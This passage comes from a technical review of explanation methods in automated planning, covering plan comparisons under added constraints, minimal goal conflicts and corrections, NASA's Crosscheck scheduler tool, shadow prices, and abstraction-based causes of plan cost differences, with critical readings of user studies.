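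The planner failed to solve 86 of the 840 restricted problems in the time allowed. These failures included 29 of the 70 questions about the difficult depot problem. The planner also failed on 30 of the 120 questions that involved removing an action, including all 20 of those about the two smallest astronaut problems. The plan for one of those two problems had only 12 actions, so perhaps all of them were necessary.

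But the planner hadn't proved any of the 86 problems impossible, and the interface reports only that "there is no plan obtained and compilation of the question failed". Proving that no plan exists requires other methods.

A second experiment tested longer conversations by adding up to twelve random constraints to each of 30 problems, with five minutes of planning time per step. The planner could still solve 20 of the 30 problems with all twelve constraints. On three of the others, it failed at the fifth question or sooner, and five is about as many questions as people asked in the user study described below. The difficulty usually came from one awkward constraint that stayed in force for later questions. A supervisor who gets stuck may therefore do better to return to an earlier branch than to wait longer.

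These results probably overstate the method's performance a little, because the researchers discarded random questions that led to provably unsolvable problems, and a supervisor's questions could be harder than random ones. But they used POPF, a planner from 2010, on a 1.9 GHz processor, so a newer system might answer faster.

### When the foil gives a better plan

On the harder problems, many of the random questions led to a better plan than the original, even though a constraint can only remove plans from consideration. One replacement in the difficult depot problem cut the plan's duration from 256 to 171. If M\*(Π) is the lowest metric that any plan for Π can achieve, then M\*(Π × φ) can never be lower.

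This happens because the original plan wasn't optimal. A planner builds partial plans and uses estimates to decide which to extend, and it may spend most of its time on options that look promising but lead nowhere. A constraint can rule out some of these, or change the estimates and the order of the search, so that the planner reaches a good plan before its time runs out. None of the questions about the easier problems led to a better plan, perhaps because the original plans were already optimal.

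This benefits supervisors, who can find a better plan even when their reason for asking was mistaken. It also weakens the answer "B is worse", because the planner may have searched badly with the foil in place, as it did when it found the plan of 29.003 units for shelf 4. In one astronaut problem, a replacement added 2,541 to a metric of 2,880, and a supervisor can't tell from the comparison alone how much of the increase the foil caused. Unless the planner guarantees optimal plans, the supervisor has learned only that the best plan the planner found with B is worse than the original.

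### Systems that change continuously

In work first published in 2020 and later collected in a thesis, Sarwar extended model restriction to hybrid systems, where quantities such as speed, fuel or battery charge keep changing between actions. The models use PDDL+, a version of PDDL with processes, which change quantities over time, and events, which happen automatically when their conditions hold.

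In the main example, a car has to travel at least 30 units of distance and stop within 50 units of time. The planner can raise or lower the car's acceleration one step at a time, between −1 and 1. The planner SMTPlan+ produced a slow plan in which the car accelerates for 1 unit of time, coasts for 30 and then brakes, for a total of 32.

A supervisor might ask why the car stops accelerating at time 1 instead of accelerating further. The car's acceleration was already at the limit of 1, so Sarwar dropped this limit for the imposed action to make the foil possible. The resulting hypothetical plan takes only 12 units, apparently a great improvement, but the car reaches an acceleration of 2, which the original model forbids. This breaks the definition of the constraint operator, and the plan would have failed the check against the original model that Krarup and colleagues include.

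The supervisor can get a better answer by asking why the plan isn't shorter. Each new plan must then take less time than the last. Over nine further rounds, the total time fell from 32 to 10.95, with the acceleration limit in force throughout, and then SMTPlan+ found nothing shorter. Simple mechanics confirms that the last plan was almost the shortest possible. The fastest car accelerates fully for half the time T and brakes for the other half, covering a distance of (T/2)². Setting this equal to 30 gives T = 2√30, or about 10.95. Most planning problems have no such formula, so the supervisor wouldn't know whether the planner had missed a shorter plan.

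The original plan, then, took almost three times as long as necessary, which affects every comparison with it. Sarwar gave the same task to two other planners, whose plans took 39 and 11.003 units. Each planner then replanned with an action in its own plan delayed. The delay shortened the SMTPlan+ plan by 14 units but lengthened the others by 1 and 0.5. Whether a foil looks like an improvement can depend on how good the original plan was.

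Sarwar also describes a web tool that lets users choose between two planners and automates the search for a shorter plan. The tool repeatedly halves the range in which the shortest achievable duration could lie, so the supervisor does not have to keep asking for a shorter plan.

Hybrid planning is still hard enough to limit the method. One test problem requires a generator to run for 1,000 units of time while drawing fuel from reserve tanks. Two of the three planners couldn't produce even the original plan within an hour and 4 GB of memory. With three reserve tanks, SMTPlan+ produced the original plan but answered only three of the eight questions.

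### What users made of the comparisons

Twenty volunteers tried the interface built by Krarup and colleagues. They imagined that they worked in the warehouse and questioned its plan until they were satisfied or saw no further use in asking. Ten of them saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, while the other ten saw the same plans without highlighting. The group with highlighting asked an average of 5.1 questions over 24 minutes, and the other group asked an average of 3.7 over 21 minutes.

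Afterwards, everyone rated their satisfaction with the explanations on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4 with highlighting and 3 without. The article probably describes the scale backwards. It defines 1 as "strongly agree" and 5 as "strongly disagree", which would make the highlighted group less satisfied, but it later interprets 4 as "somewhat agree", and the participants' comments were mostly favourable.

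The article also reports a significant difference between the groups (t = 5.57, p = 0.0000001), without specifying whether each person's answers were averaged before the test. With 20 people, this t would give a p of about 0.00003. The published p fits about 160 answers, or eight per person, so the test probably treated answers from the same person as independent. Doing so exaggerates the strength of the evidence, although highlighting may well have helped.

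The study provides less evidence about model restriction itself, because both groups could ask questions and received hypothetical plans, and only the display differed. The researchers didn't test whether anyone understood the warehouse better or could tell a good plan from a bad one. They acknowledge that people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood.

In written comments, participants in the highlighted group said it was useful to see how a change affected the plan, but they also wanted to know the rules behind it and the logic of each decision. One suggested an answer "in the format of a sentence". Another expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". The interface marks the actions that differ, but the supervisor has to work out how those differences affect the total. For pallet 2, it would show Jerry's drive to shelf 6 in green because the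 drive starts 11 units later, but it would not mention that he was waiting for Tom.

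## Why an alternative is impossible: finding the conflicting requirements

When a foil is impossible, the planner has no hypothetical plan to show. The supervisor still needs to know which requirements rule it out and what they would have to give up to get it.

### Conflicts and corrections

Suppose a drone has 60 minutes of battery and its operators want four surveys. Survey A takes 30 minutes, B takes 25, C takes 20 and D takes 10. That makes 85 minutes, so the drone can't do them all.

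A minimal conflict is a set of requirements that no plan can meet together, although each smaller subset has a plan that meets it. A, B and C form a minimal conflict because together they take 75 minutes, which is too long, but any two of them fit. So do A, B and D, which take 65 minutes. The full set of four surveys is also impossible, but it isn't minimal, because A, B and C are already impossible without D.

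A minimal correction is a set of requirements whose removal makes the remaining ones achievable, but only if the whole set is removed. The drone's requirements have three minimal corrections, {A}, {B} and {C, D}. Dropping A leaves 55 minutes of surveys, dropping B leaves exactly 60, and dropping both C and D leaves 55. Dropping only C or only D is not enough.

Every correction must hit every conflict, meaning it must include at least one requirement from each. If it missed one, that whole conflict would remain, and no plan could meet it. Conversely, once a correction hits every minimal conflict, the remaining requirements are achievable, because any impossible set contains a minimal conflict. One can find that conflict by removing requirements until removing any more would make the set achievable. In the drone's case, A hits both conflicts, and so does B. The only other way is to hit one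 conflict with C and the other with D.

Fouilhé and colleagues give exact rules for turning these sets into answers. Let T be the goals the current plan achieves, F the goals it misses, and Q the missed goals the supervisor asks about. For "why not Q?", the program takes every minimal conflict within T ∪ Q and removes Q from it. For "how could I have Q?", it takes every minimal correction that contains no goals from Q and removes F from it. In both cases, it discards any result that contains a smaller one.

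If the drone's plan does A, C and D, then T is {A, C, D}, and both F and Q are {B}. Removing B from the two conflicts leaves {A, C} and {A, D}, so the answer to "why not B?" is "B cannot be combined with both A and C, or with both A and D". The corrections that don't contain B are {A} and {C, D}, so the answer to "how could I have B?" is "drop A, or drop both C and D".

Sometimes the first rule finds no conflict, so the supervisor can have Q without giving anything up. Q was missing from the plan only because nobody had told the planner to include it. But if all the requirements in a conflict belong to Q, giving up requirements outside Q will not help.

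### Finding all the conflicts

*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) finds the conflicts by calling a planner repeatedly to test whether some plan achieves a given set of goals within a cost limit. With n goals there are 2ⁿ possible sets, but many tests are unnecessary. If a set is achievable, so are all its subsets, and if it is impossible, so is every larger set that contains it.

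One of their two algorithms, systematic weakening, starts with all the goals and removes one at a time from any set that proves impossible. For the drone, it tests the full set and then the four sets of three. {A, C, D} and {B, C, D} turn out to be achievable, so every pair except {A, B} must be achievable too. The algorithm tests that pair and finishes after six tests. The minimal conflicts are the impossible sets that become achievable whichever goal the algorithm removes.

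The other algorithm, systematic strengthening, starts with no goals and adds one at a time to any set it finds achievable. It needs 15 tests for the drone because most sets of surveys fit. It can still be faster on real problems, since finding a plan is often easier than proving that none exists.

Eifler and colleagues ran strengthening and weakening on 1,517 benchmark tasks, with 30 minutes for each. When the budget was a quarter of the lowest known cost of achieving every goal, the best version of strengthening finished 1,026 tasks and the best version of weakening finished 1,005. When the budget was three-quarters of that cost, the numbers fell to 580 and 547. A planner that only had to find the most valuable achievable set of goals solved 1,088 tasks with the smaller budget and 705 with the larger one. Finding every conflict is therefore harder than finding one best plan, but still feasible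 for many of these tasks.

Because the tests differ only in their goals, they explore many of the same states. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) describes two ways to avoid repeating that work. The first builds a compact representation of every state the machine can reach within the budget and checks each set of goals against it. The second searches through the states and keeps a list of the largest sets of goals achieved so far.

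For the drone, the second method would end with {A, B}, {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}. The goals missing from each of these sets form the minimal corrections {C, D}, {B} and {A}. The program then recovers the conflicts by finding the minimal sets that contain at least one goal from every correction. These are {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, the same two conflicts as before.

If this search runs out of time, it may have missed some achievable sets of goals. The program could then report a conflict between goals that a plan can achieve together. An interface that stops the search early should present the conflicts it reports as provisional.

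A program can also save time by waiting for the supervisor's question before looking for conflicts. If the supervisor asks only about B, the program can make B compulsory and look for conflicts among the other three surveys. Computing everything beforehand, however, makes each answer immediate.

### Turning preferences into goals

Supervisors also care about how a machine achieves its goals. Eifler and colleagues use the term plan property for anything that is true or false of a plan, such as "the drone visits X before Y". Property p entails property q if every plan with p also has q. Each minimal conflict corresponds to several entailments. If {A, B, C} is a minimal conflict, for instance, then every plan with B lacks A or C, and every plan with both A and B lacks C.

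To look for conflicts that involve "visit X before Y", a program first turns the property into an ordinary goal. It adds a record to the planning model that starts at "neither visited" and changes permanently to "satisfied" if the drone reaches X first or "failed" if it reaches Y first. The goal is for the record to be "satisfied" at the end of the plan. Whoever writes the property has to decide whether a plan that visits X but never Y should count as satisfying it.

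Some properties, such as a requirement that two packages travel in the same truck, depend on which actions a plan uses. For these, the program records the plan's actions much as model restriction does, but with one fact for each relevant group of actions. After the last ordinary action, extra steps check these facts against a formula that expresses the property.

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives an example with two trucks, five packages and eleven properties, with ten minimal conflicts among the properties. One conflict is between keeping the red truck off the road from the café to the packing station and using one truck for both packages 0 and 2. A supervisor who asks why the red truck doesn't avoid that road learns that avoiding it would prevent the two packages from sharing a truck.

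The answers can mention only properties that somebody has listed. If a supervisor wants the drone to stay away from a school but nobody has listed that requirement, no conflict will include it.

### Every plan or one example

With model restriction, the planner would answer "why not B?" with a single plan that contains B. The drone could do both A and B by skipping C and D, but if the planner returned a plan for B, C and D, the supervisor could conclude that doing B means giving up A. Eifler and colleagues object to side-by-side plans for this reason. A minimal conflict, by contrast, holds for every plan in the model, so it could never include Jerry's useless set-up of shelf 3 in the warehouse, which many plans do without.

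A conflict is a stronger answer than an example plan, but it is harder to compute because it requires proof that no plan meets all the requirements in it. It is also more abstract, since it shows what must be given up but not what the new schedule would look like. Eifler and Hoffmann propose combining the two. A supervisor could use the corrections to decide what to give up, then inspect a resulting plan.

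### What people achieved with conflict explanations

Eifler and Hoffmann first tried their tool on six planning researchers, only three of whom could ask questions. Those three each reached 9 of a possible 14 points, while the others averaged 7.3, but six people are too few for the scores to mean much. Almost everyone began by selecting goals that no plan could achieve together, and the tool couldn't yet explain why.

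Eifler's thesis includes a much larger study, first published in 2022, which filled that gap. Online participants worked on three tasks: delivering packages, organising a parent's afternoon, and planning for a Mars rover. In each, they had up to 30 minutes to choose which goals the next plan must achieve, look at the plan, and revise their choice. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and the total determined a bonus of up to £2.50 on top of the £5 fee. Neither the planner nor the explanations used the points.

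The researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the tool that let them ask questions or one that didn't. They analysed 50 people in each group for each task, except in the parent's afternoon task, where the group that could ask questions had 70. Many participants did more than one task, always with the same version.

Average scores were higher with questions throughout all three tasks. The table shows p-values for the difference in averages. A small value means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

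| Task | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's afternoon | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the rover task, people who couldn't ask questions had caught up by the end. Eifler suggests that experience with the tool matters more in this task because it has more complicated constraints and the most conflicts. But even among people who had used the tool before, the advantage of being able to ask questions was not statistically significant (p = 0.40 after 30 minutes). Each of these groups had about 25 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

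The researchers' exclusions weaken the two positive results. They removed anyone in the group with access to questions who never asked one. In total they excluded 31 of the 139 people recruited to that group, compared with 5 of the 92 in the other. People who ignore a feature of the tool may also put less effort into the task, so removing them from only one group could account for part of the difference between the groups. Comparing everyone as originally assigned would have been safer.

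People who could ask questions rated their helpfulness at about 6 out of 7. But the two groups' confidence about which goals could go together did not differ significantly in any task. The questions may have helped people find good combinations without making them more confident about which goals were compatible. The study is still better evidence for conflict explanations than the later 131-person study of language models, in which every participant received such explanations.

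The participants who couldn't ask questions also described the explanations they would have liked. About 16% of their answers were requests to see conflicts between goals. Another 14% were about how the task worked, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, which a list of conflicts wouldn't explain.

### Choosing which conflict to show

The drone's two conflicts can be stated in one sentence, but other tasks have far more. The family task that Fouilhé and colleagues used had 19 goals, with 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. The same number of goals can produce many more conflicts. If 19 surveys all took the same time and the battery lasted for only eight of them, every group of nine would be a minimal conflict, and there are 92,378 such groups.

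The answer leaves out many conflicts because it includes only goals that the supervisor asked about or that the current plan achieves. If many remain, the interface can show the smallest first, since they are the easiest to read. It can also favour conflicts whose goals resemble those in the question. Eifler suggests that someone who asks about an X-ray image of a crater probably cares more about other X-ray images than about a road on the far side of the map. If a supervisor adds a goal that makes the task impossible, Eifler and Hoffmann recommend showing the conflicts that involve that goal.

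Another option is to rank the goals by importance and show the conflicts that matter most under that ranking. Eifler decided against this because supervisors in this kind of planning are still working out what they want, so a ranking collected at the start could hide a conflict that would have changed their minds.

Some long lists of conflicts can be summarized briefly. In one benchmark based on the card game Freecell, the goals are to finish four suits, and any three of them form a minimal conflict. Eifler and colleagues point out that all four conflicts could be replaced by the statement that the player can finish only two suits. Their program doesn't find such summaries.

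For a supervisor who intends to change the plan, one well-chosen correction is more useful than one conflict. A single conflict proves that B doesn't fit into the current plan, but it doesn't show how to make room for B. A supervisor who learns only that B cannot go with A and C might drop C, and then discover that A, B and D don't fit either. The correction in this example is to drop A, which is certain to make room for B.

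The supervisor may also refuse to drop any goal and ask why the goals conflict. Eifler answers with the smallest change to the task that would remove the conflict. Surveys A, B and D conflict because the drone is 5 minutes short of battery. With 15 extra minutes it could do any three surveys, and with 25 it could do all four. Someone has to tell the program which changes are realistic, since suggesting a longer battery life is useful only if the operators can get a bigger battery.

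### Finding the step that fails

When a single goal is impossible on its own, the minimal set of conflicting goals contains only that goal, so the supervisor learns nothing new. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) instead looks for a step on the way to the goal that no plan can complete.

Their method begins with simplified versions of the planning model, which leave out certain facts and every condition that depends on them. When enough is left out, the task becomes solvable. The program then searches for the least detail that would make the task unsolvable again if restored. From a version that is still solvable, it extracts landmarks, which are conditions that every plan must bring about at some point, often in a certain order. It then tests these landmarks in the more detailed version and reports the first one that no plan can reach in the required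 order. Adding further detail can only remove plans, so a landmark that fails there must also fail in the full model.

In the warehouse example, if Tom loads pallet 2 at time 3, both robots are left holding pallets. Without the rule that a robot needs empty hands to set up a shelf, the task would be possible, and every plan would include setting up shelf 6 before a robot unloads pallet 1 there. With the rule, neither robot can set up shelf 6. The supervisor would learn which step fails and which rule blocks it.

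The program adds the supervisor's suggested alternative, the foil, to the model as a constraint on acceptable plans. It can therefore explain why a task is impossible, whether it was impossible from the start or became impossible only with the suggestion added. On five sets of benchmark problems, the average time to produce an explanation ranged from under a second for problems about lifts to about six minutes for those about rovers.

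Sreedharan and colleagues also asked online participants which explanations they preferred in a dialogue about delivering a package. In one comparison, 37 of 39 people chose an explanation based on the failed milestone, with or without an example, over a list of three failed plans. In another, about three-quarters of 60 people preferred an explanation that included the milestone to one that showed only a failed plan. The second result is weak because two of the three options included the milestone, so random choices would have given two-thirds. Neither comparison tested whether people understood the problem better.

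*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) extends the idea to systems that change continuously. In its example, a rover on a grid of 25 cells must collect soil from cell 1 and rock from cell 14, then reach its base. Its battery drains at different rates on flat ground, on slopes and at the sampling sites.

The program first considers only which cells connect, ignoring the battery and the details of movement. It finds the longest sequence of cells common to all routes up to a length limit. The rover must pass through cells 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14 in that order. A second program then restores the battery and movement details and tests whether the rover can reach each of these cells in turn. With 10 units of charge, the first cell it can't reach is 13.

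That shows the supervisor where the plan fails, but not why. They would still have to discover that the battery runs out before cell 13, and determine whether a larger charge or skipping a sample would fix this.

### Why an activity is missing from the Mars rover's schedule

NASA uses a related kind of explanation for Perseverance, its Mars 2020 rover. A ground program called Copilot schedules the rover's activities, and a companion tool called Crosscheck shows operators why an activity is missing from the schedule. Both were in daily use by March 2021, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021).

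Copilot, the ground scheduler, places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, explain that it works this way to match the scheduler designed for the rover, whose computer is too slow to reconsider earlier choices. An activity can therefore fail to be scheduled because of one that Copilot placed much earlier.

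Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in the scheduling order at which the missing activity no longer fits. If that activity was fortieth in line, the tool reruns the scheduler with only about the first twenty activities and the missing one. If the missing activity now fits, the obstacle comes later in the order, and if not, it comes earlier. Crosscheck halves the range each time and finds the point in about six runs.

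Crosscheck then works out when the activity could take place under each of seven kinds of constraint, such as its permitted start times, the activities it must follow, and the equipment it shares with others. Suppose a photograph must start between 11:00 and 12:00 but has to follow a drive that ends at 13:00. Each constraint leaves some usable time, but the two have none in common. The operators could resolve this conflict by allowing a later photograph or an earlier drive. Crosscheck looks first for single constraints with no usable time, then for pairs with none in common, then for groups of three, and so on. The smallest groups it finds are called minimal conflicts. In realistic plans, no minimal conflict had more than three constraints, so the explanations stay short.

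If the constraints do leave a common time, the cause must be something else, such as too little energy, too much power used at once, or a heater that can't run at that hour. A shortage of energy rarely has a single cause, so Crosscheck lists everything that used energy earlier, largest amounts first. In one example, warming the rover's drive system and arm accounted for more than 90% of the energy listed. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the list can mislead because it includes energy used before the battery was last full, which no longer matters.

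Unlike the conflicts between the drone's surveys, Crosscheck's reasons apply to only one run of the scheduler, so an activity that Copilot failed to schedule may still be possible. If the drive could just as well have ended at 10:00, a schedule with the photograph exists, and Copilot missed it because it placed the drive first and didn't move it.

During development, its future users tested the tool every week. Agrawal and colleagues report that in most cases these users could see what to change from Crosscheck's short notes alone, but give no figures. Newcomers found some of the terms unfamiliar and needed to know that Copilot works in order of priority.

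Since October 2023, the rover has mostly used its onboard planner, which can reschedule activities when one finishes early or fails. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, a talk by Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, still listed Crosscheck among the ground tools, as a way to catch missing activities before the plan goes to Mars. But the schedule on the rover can now differ greatly from the one Crosscheck explained, so the team built more tools that use the rover's data to reconstruct what the rover scheduled and did.

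## Why an alternative is worse: binding constraints and costs

When a foil is possible but worse, model restriction shows the supervisor how much worse it is, but not why, which some users of the warehouse interface wanted to know. A program usually has to search for the reason, though in some planning problems the solver produces it along with the plan, as a number for each limit that measures how much the plan would improve if that limit were loosened slightly.

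### Slack, binding constraints and shadow prices

Suppose a fleet of drones surveys x square kilometres in the north and y in the south. Each square kilometre is worth 3 points in the north and 2 in the south, so the plan metric is 3x + 2y, and here higher is better. The fleet has three limits:

- The batteries provide 100 minutes of flight, and a square kilometre takes 2 minutes in the north and 1 in the south, so 2x + y ≤ 100.
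- The data link can carry images of 80 square kilometres, so x + y ≤ 80.
- The northern area covers 40 square kilometres, so x ≤ 40.

The best plan is x = 20 and y = 60, which scores 180. A constraint's slack is the part of its limit that a plan leaves unused. This plan uses all the battery and all the link capacity, so neither has any slack, while the northern area has a slack of 20. Schedules have slack too. In the warehouse plan, Tom could leave shelf 1 up to 1.5 units later without delaying Jerry.

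A constraint binds the best plan if loosening it would allow a better one. With one more minute of battery, the fleet could survey 21 square kilometres in the north and 59 in the south, for 181 points. With one more unit of link capacity, it could survey 19 in the north and 62 in the south, also for 181 points. The shadow price of a constraint is the gain in points per unit of loosening, so battery and link capacity each have a shadow price of 1. The limit on northern area has a shadow price of 0 because the plan leaves half of that area unsurveyed.

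A shadow price is a rate of change, which Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) compares to a derivative. It holds only within a range (lecture slides, *Sensitivity Analysis 2*). The battery's shadow price of 1 holds between 80 and 120 minutes. At 120 minutes, the fleet can survey the whole northern area and 40 square kilometres in the south. More charge would add nothing because the link is already full.

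At exactly 120 minutes, then, the battery constraint has no slack, but loosening it would achieve nothing. Some course notes, including USMA's *Lesson 52* (2025), define a binding constraint as any constraint without slack. An interface that used this definition could lead a supervisor to buy batteries that wouldn't help.

### The limit that counts against the foil

The supervisor asks, "why not 40 in the north?" With x fixed at 40, the north uses 80 minutes of battery and leaves 20 for the south. The foil therefore has y = 20 and scores 160. The battery still binds, but the link now has a slack of 20.

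The two limits that bind the original plan have equal shadow prices, yet they affect the comparison in opposite ways:

| Change to the limits | Best plan | Best plan with 40 in the north | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 160 | 20 |
| 20 more minutes of battery | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 20 more units of link capacity | 200 | 160 | 40 |

The foil would be the best plan if there were 20 more minutes. With 20 more units of link capacity instead, the best plan would be to abandon the north altogether, and the gap between it and the foil would grow.

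The constraints that bind the original plan may not be the ones that limit the foil's score, so a program has to compute shadow prices for the restricted model as well. With 40 square kilometres fixed in the north, an extra minute of battery adds 2 points to the foil's score, and an extra unit of link capacity adds nothing. The same minute adds 1 point to the original plan's score, so it narrows the gap by 1 point.

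A supervisor who saw only the original plan's shadow prices might pay for a faster link to survey the north. *Shadow Prices*, a guide for managers and instructors, warns that people who build their own linear models often misread these prices, which can lead to unwarranted capital investments.

### All-or-nothing choices

The survey problem is a linear program because the quantities can take any value within the limits, and the score and the limits are weighted sums of those quantities. Shadow prices rely on this because they are based on the assumption that a little more of a resource allows a little more of an activity.

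Suppose instead that a drone has 100 minutes of battery and two sites to survey. Each site takes 60 minutes and is worth 60 points, with nothing for a partial survey. The best plan covers one site and leaves 40 minutes unused. Because the battery has slack, its shadow price is 0, and one more minute would not raise the score. But 20 more minutes would allow both surveys and double the score. If the supervisor asks "why not both sites?", only the battery limit rules that out, which a shadow price of 0 does not show.

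A solver may also report the value of extra time from a version of the problem that allows fractions. In that version, the drone would survey one and two-thirds sites, and each extra minute would appear to add 1 point. But the drone can only survey whole sites, so the score stays the same until it has 20 extra minutes, when it rises by 60 points.

Williams (1997), in *Integer programming and pricing revisited*, describes one of the earliest attempts to find better prices for such problems, made by Gomory and Baumol in 1960. Their method sometimes put a price on a resource that was not fully used. Klevorick and Alcaly (1966), in *A Note on the Dual Prices of Integer Programs*, treated this as a defect and proposed a correction, though they conceded that it might not be entirely satisfactory. It may not be a defect when explaining a foil, since the drone's battery has minutes left over and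 still rules out the second site. Mukherjee and Chatterjee (2003), in *The Marginal Unit Shadow Price and its relationship to the Average Shadow Price*, define a price for resources that come only in fixed steps.

Shadow prices also measure the effect of relaxing one limit at a time, which is a problem in schedules where some improvements help only in combination. In the warehouse plan, Jerry sets off for shelf 6 at time 8, when he reaches shelf 5 and Tom's arrival at shelf 1 frees shelf 6. Speeding up only Tom's earlier actions or only Jerry's would not let Jerry leave sooner, but speeding up both would shorten the plan.

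Most of what a planner decides is all-or-nothing, such as which robot loads which pallet. Explaining these choices usually takes a different method.

### Removing details until the difference disappears

In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) look for a detail of the planning model without which the foil would cost no more than the original plan, and cite that detail as the cause of the foil's higher cost.

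In one example, a driver has to deliver meat and cereals from a depot. The cereal customer is 10 minutes from the depot, the meat customer is 20 minutes from it, and the two customers are 15 minutes apart. Meat spoils after 22 minutes unless it is refrigerated. In the best plan, the driver takes a refrigerated truck and delivers the cereals first, and the trip takes 25 minutes. The supervisor asks why the driver doesn't use the ordinary truck. The meat would spoil in that truck if the cereals were delivered first, so the driver would have to deliver the meat first, and the trip would take 35 minutes.

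The program finds the cause as follows:

1. It starts from the original model and the restricted model, whose plans take 25 and 35 minutes.
2. It removes the same detail from both models. It can delete a fact everywhere, delete it only from the preconditions of actions, let an action take any length of time, or let a scheduled event happen at any time.
3. It plans again with both simplified models.
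4. If the metrics of the two new plans differ by less than a set margin, it reports the detail it removed. Otherwise, it tries another detail, and after the single details it tries combinations.

If the meat didn't spoil at 22 minutes, the ordinary truck could take the short route too, and both plans would take 25 minutes. The spoilage is therefore a cause of the difference. The program reports this in the planning model's notation, so something else still has to turn it into a sentence.

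This kind of simplification is called abstraction. It can add possible plans but must never rule out one that was valid before. The same procedure works for an impossible foil, where the program searches for details whose removal makes the foil possible at a similar cost.

In the warehouse, abstraction could supply the reason that the interface left out. Making Tom load pallet 2 lengthens the plan from 20 units to 23.5. If two robots could occupy the same location, Jerry wouldn't have to wait for Tom, and a plan in which Tom delivered the pallet himself would take 20.5. The rule that keeps the robots apart therefore accounts for 3 of the 3.5 extra units. Without that rule, a plan that met the foil literally, with Tom loading the pallet but not delivering it, would take no extra time, because he could lift the pallet and put it straight back without delaying anyone.

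Many different removals can make a difference disappear, so passing the test does not make an explanation useful. In the delivery problem, the program examined 585 combinations of details, and 489 of them passed. The first to pass, and apparently the first it tried, was removing the fact that records which truck the food is in. Without this fact, the refrigerated truck could stay at the depot and keep the meat fresh while the ordinary truck delivered it. The supervisor would have been told that the ordinary truck is slower because food has to be in a truck.

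The program ranks answers first by the fewest removals and then by the smallest change to the quality of the original plan. This odd answer tied with seven others, including the spoiling of the meat.

The search can also be slow because every test requires planning again. On six small problems, the program took between 20 seconds and almost three hours to find its first acceptable answer. The slowest case involved a rover that had lost its ability to sample soil and rock, and the program had to remove two requirements together. Krarup and colleagues argue that such a wait is reasonable for spacecraft teams, who often spend several hours planning a single day.

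### How people explain the same differences

To learn which of the many possible causes people would choose, the same group asked 20 people online to write explanations in place of the program (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026, *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*). The four tasks involved a delivery, a satellite taking pictures, a rover, and building two houses. Participants saw the best plan for each task, then explained why an added constraint made the plan worse or the task impossible. They did this for two constraints per task, writing 160 explanations in total.

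The researchers classed 123 explanations as causal, because they gave a reason for the difference. The other 37 only described it, for instance by noting that the new plan had more steps. The researchers then translated each reason into a removal from the planning model and checked its effect. They obtained 265 removals from 151 of the explanations:

| Effect of the removal | Count |
|---|---|
| The difference disappears and the original plan gets no better | 127 |
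| The difference disappears, but the original plan also gets better | 32 |
| The difference shrinks | 58 |
| The difference stays the same | 48 |

The researchers conclude that people explain plans by abstraction because 94% of the explanations contained at least one removal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any reason mentions a condition or a duration, and the researchers could remove either from the model.

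The 48 removals without effect show that people also name wrong causes. For example, when one constraint forced the satellite to use a second instrument, participants blamed 21 times the time needed to switch instruments on or off or to calibrate them, although the satellite could do this in parallel with other work. A program that imitated human explanations too closely would repeat such mistakes.

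The researchers had also expected people to give a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 explanations did so; 43 gave two causes and 37 gave three or more. This result suggests that an interface can mention a second cause when there is one.

### Searching for better causes

A companion article, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, uses the study to guide the search. It scores each removal on two measures. Let M and Mᶜ be the metrics of the original and hypothetical plans, and let M′ and Mᶜ′ be their values after the removal. Then:

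- convergence = 1 − |M′ − Mᶜ′| / |M − Mᶜ|
- perturbation = |M − M′| / M

The ideal removal has a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0, so the difference disappears and the original plan's quality does not change. In the delivery problem, letting the meat stay fresh achieves this. Letting the trucks drive instantly also removes the difference, but it cuts the original plan from 25 minutes to almost nothing, so its perturbation is close to 1.

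Convergence can fall below 0 in the survey problem, contrary to the article's assumption. Removing the link limit raises the best plan to 200 and leaves the foil at 160, so convergence is 1 − 40/20 = −1. A negative score is useful because it identifies a constraint that limits the original plan more than the foil. Removing the battery limit gives a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of about 0.11.

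Several rules reduce the number of combinations to test. The program ignores the order of removals and skips any combination that contains a smaller one that already works. It stops adding removals once the foil does as well as the original plan did, because more removals could only distort the original further. It also rejects removals that would add actions to the original plan.

The researchers then compared three ways of choosing which removal to try next: favouring those that left the smallest difference between the two plans, those that changed the original plan's metric least, or those that changed the fewest of its actions. They tested these on 42 tasks with random constraints. A plain search took 323 seconds on average to find the first removal that closed the gap, and 429 seconds to find the first ideal one. Favouring the fewest changed actions cut these times to 218 and 327 seconds.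 Favouring the smallest difference took slightly longer but found more ideal removals, an average of 8 per problem compared with 6.

The gains are modest because planning takes most of the time whichever model the program tries next. The plain search already used the new rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much those rules helped. The two measures also don't solve the problem of odd causes. The removal that let food travel outside a truck would score about as well as letting the meat stay fresh. The researchers haven't yet tested whether supervisors find the resulting explanations useful.

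### Comparing plans objective by objective

Sometimes a supervisor's priorities differ from the planner's scoring. In the survey, the foil gains 20 square kilometres in the north, worth 60 points, and loses 40 square kilometres in the south, worth 80 points. A supervisor who valued the north at 5 points per square kilometre instead of 3 would prefer the foil. Telling this supervisor about the battery would not address the disagreement, which is about how many points the north is worth.

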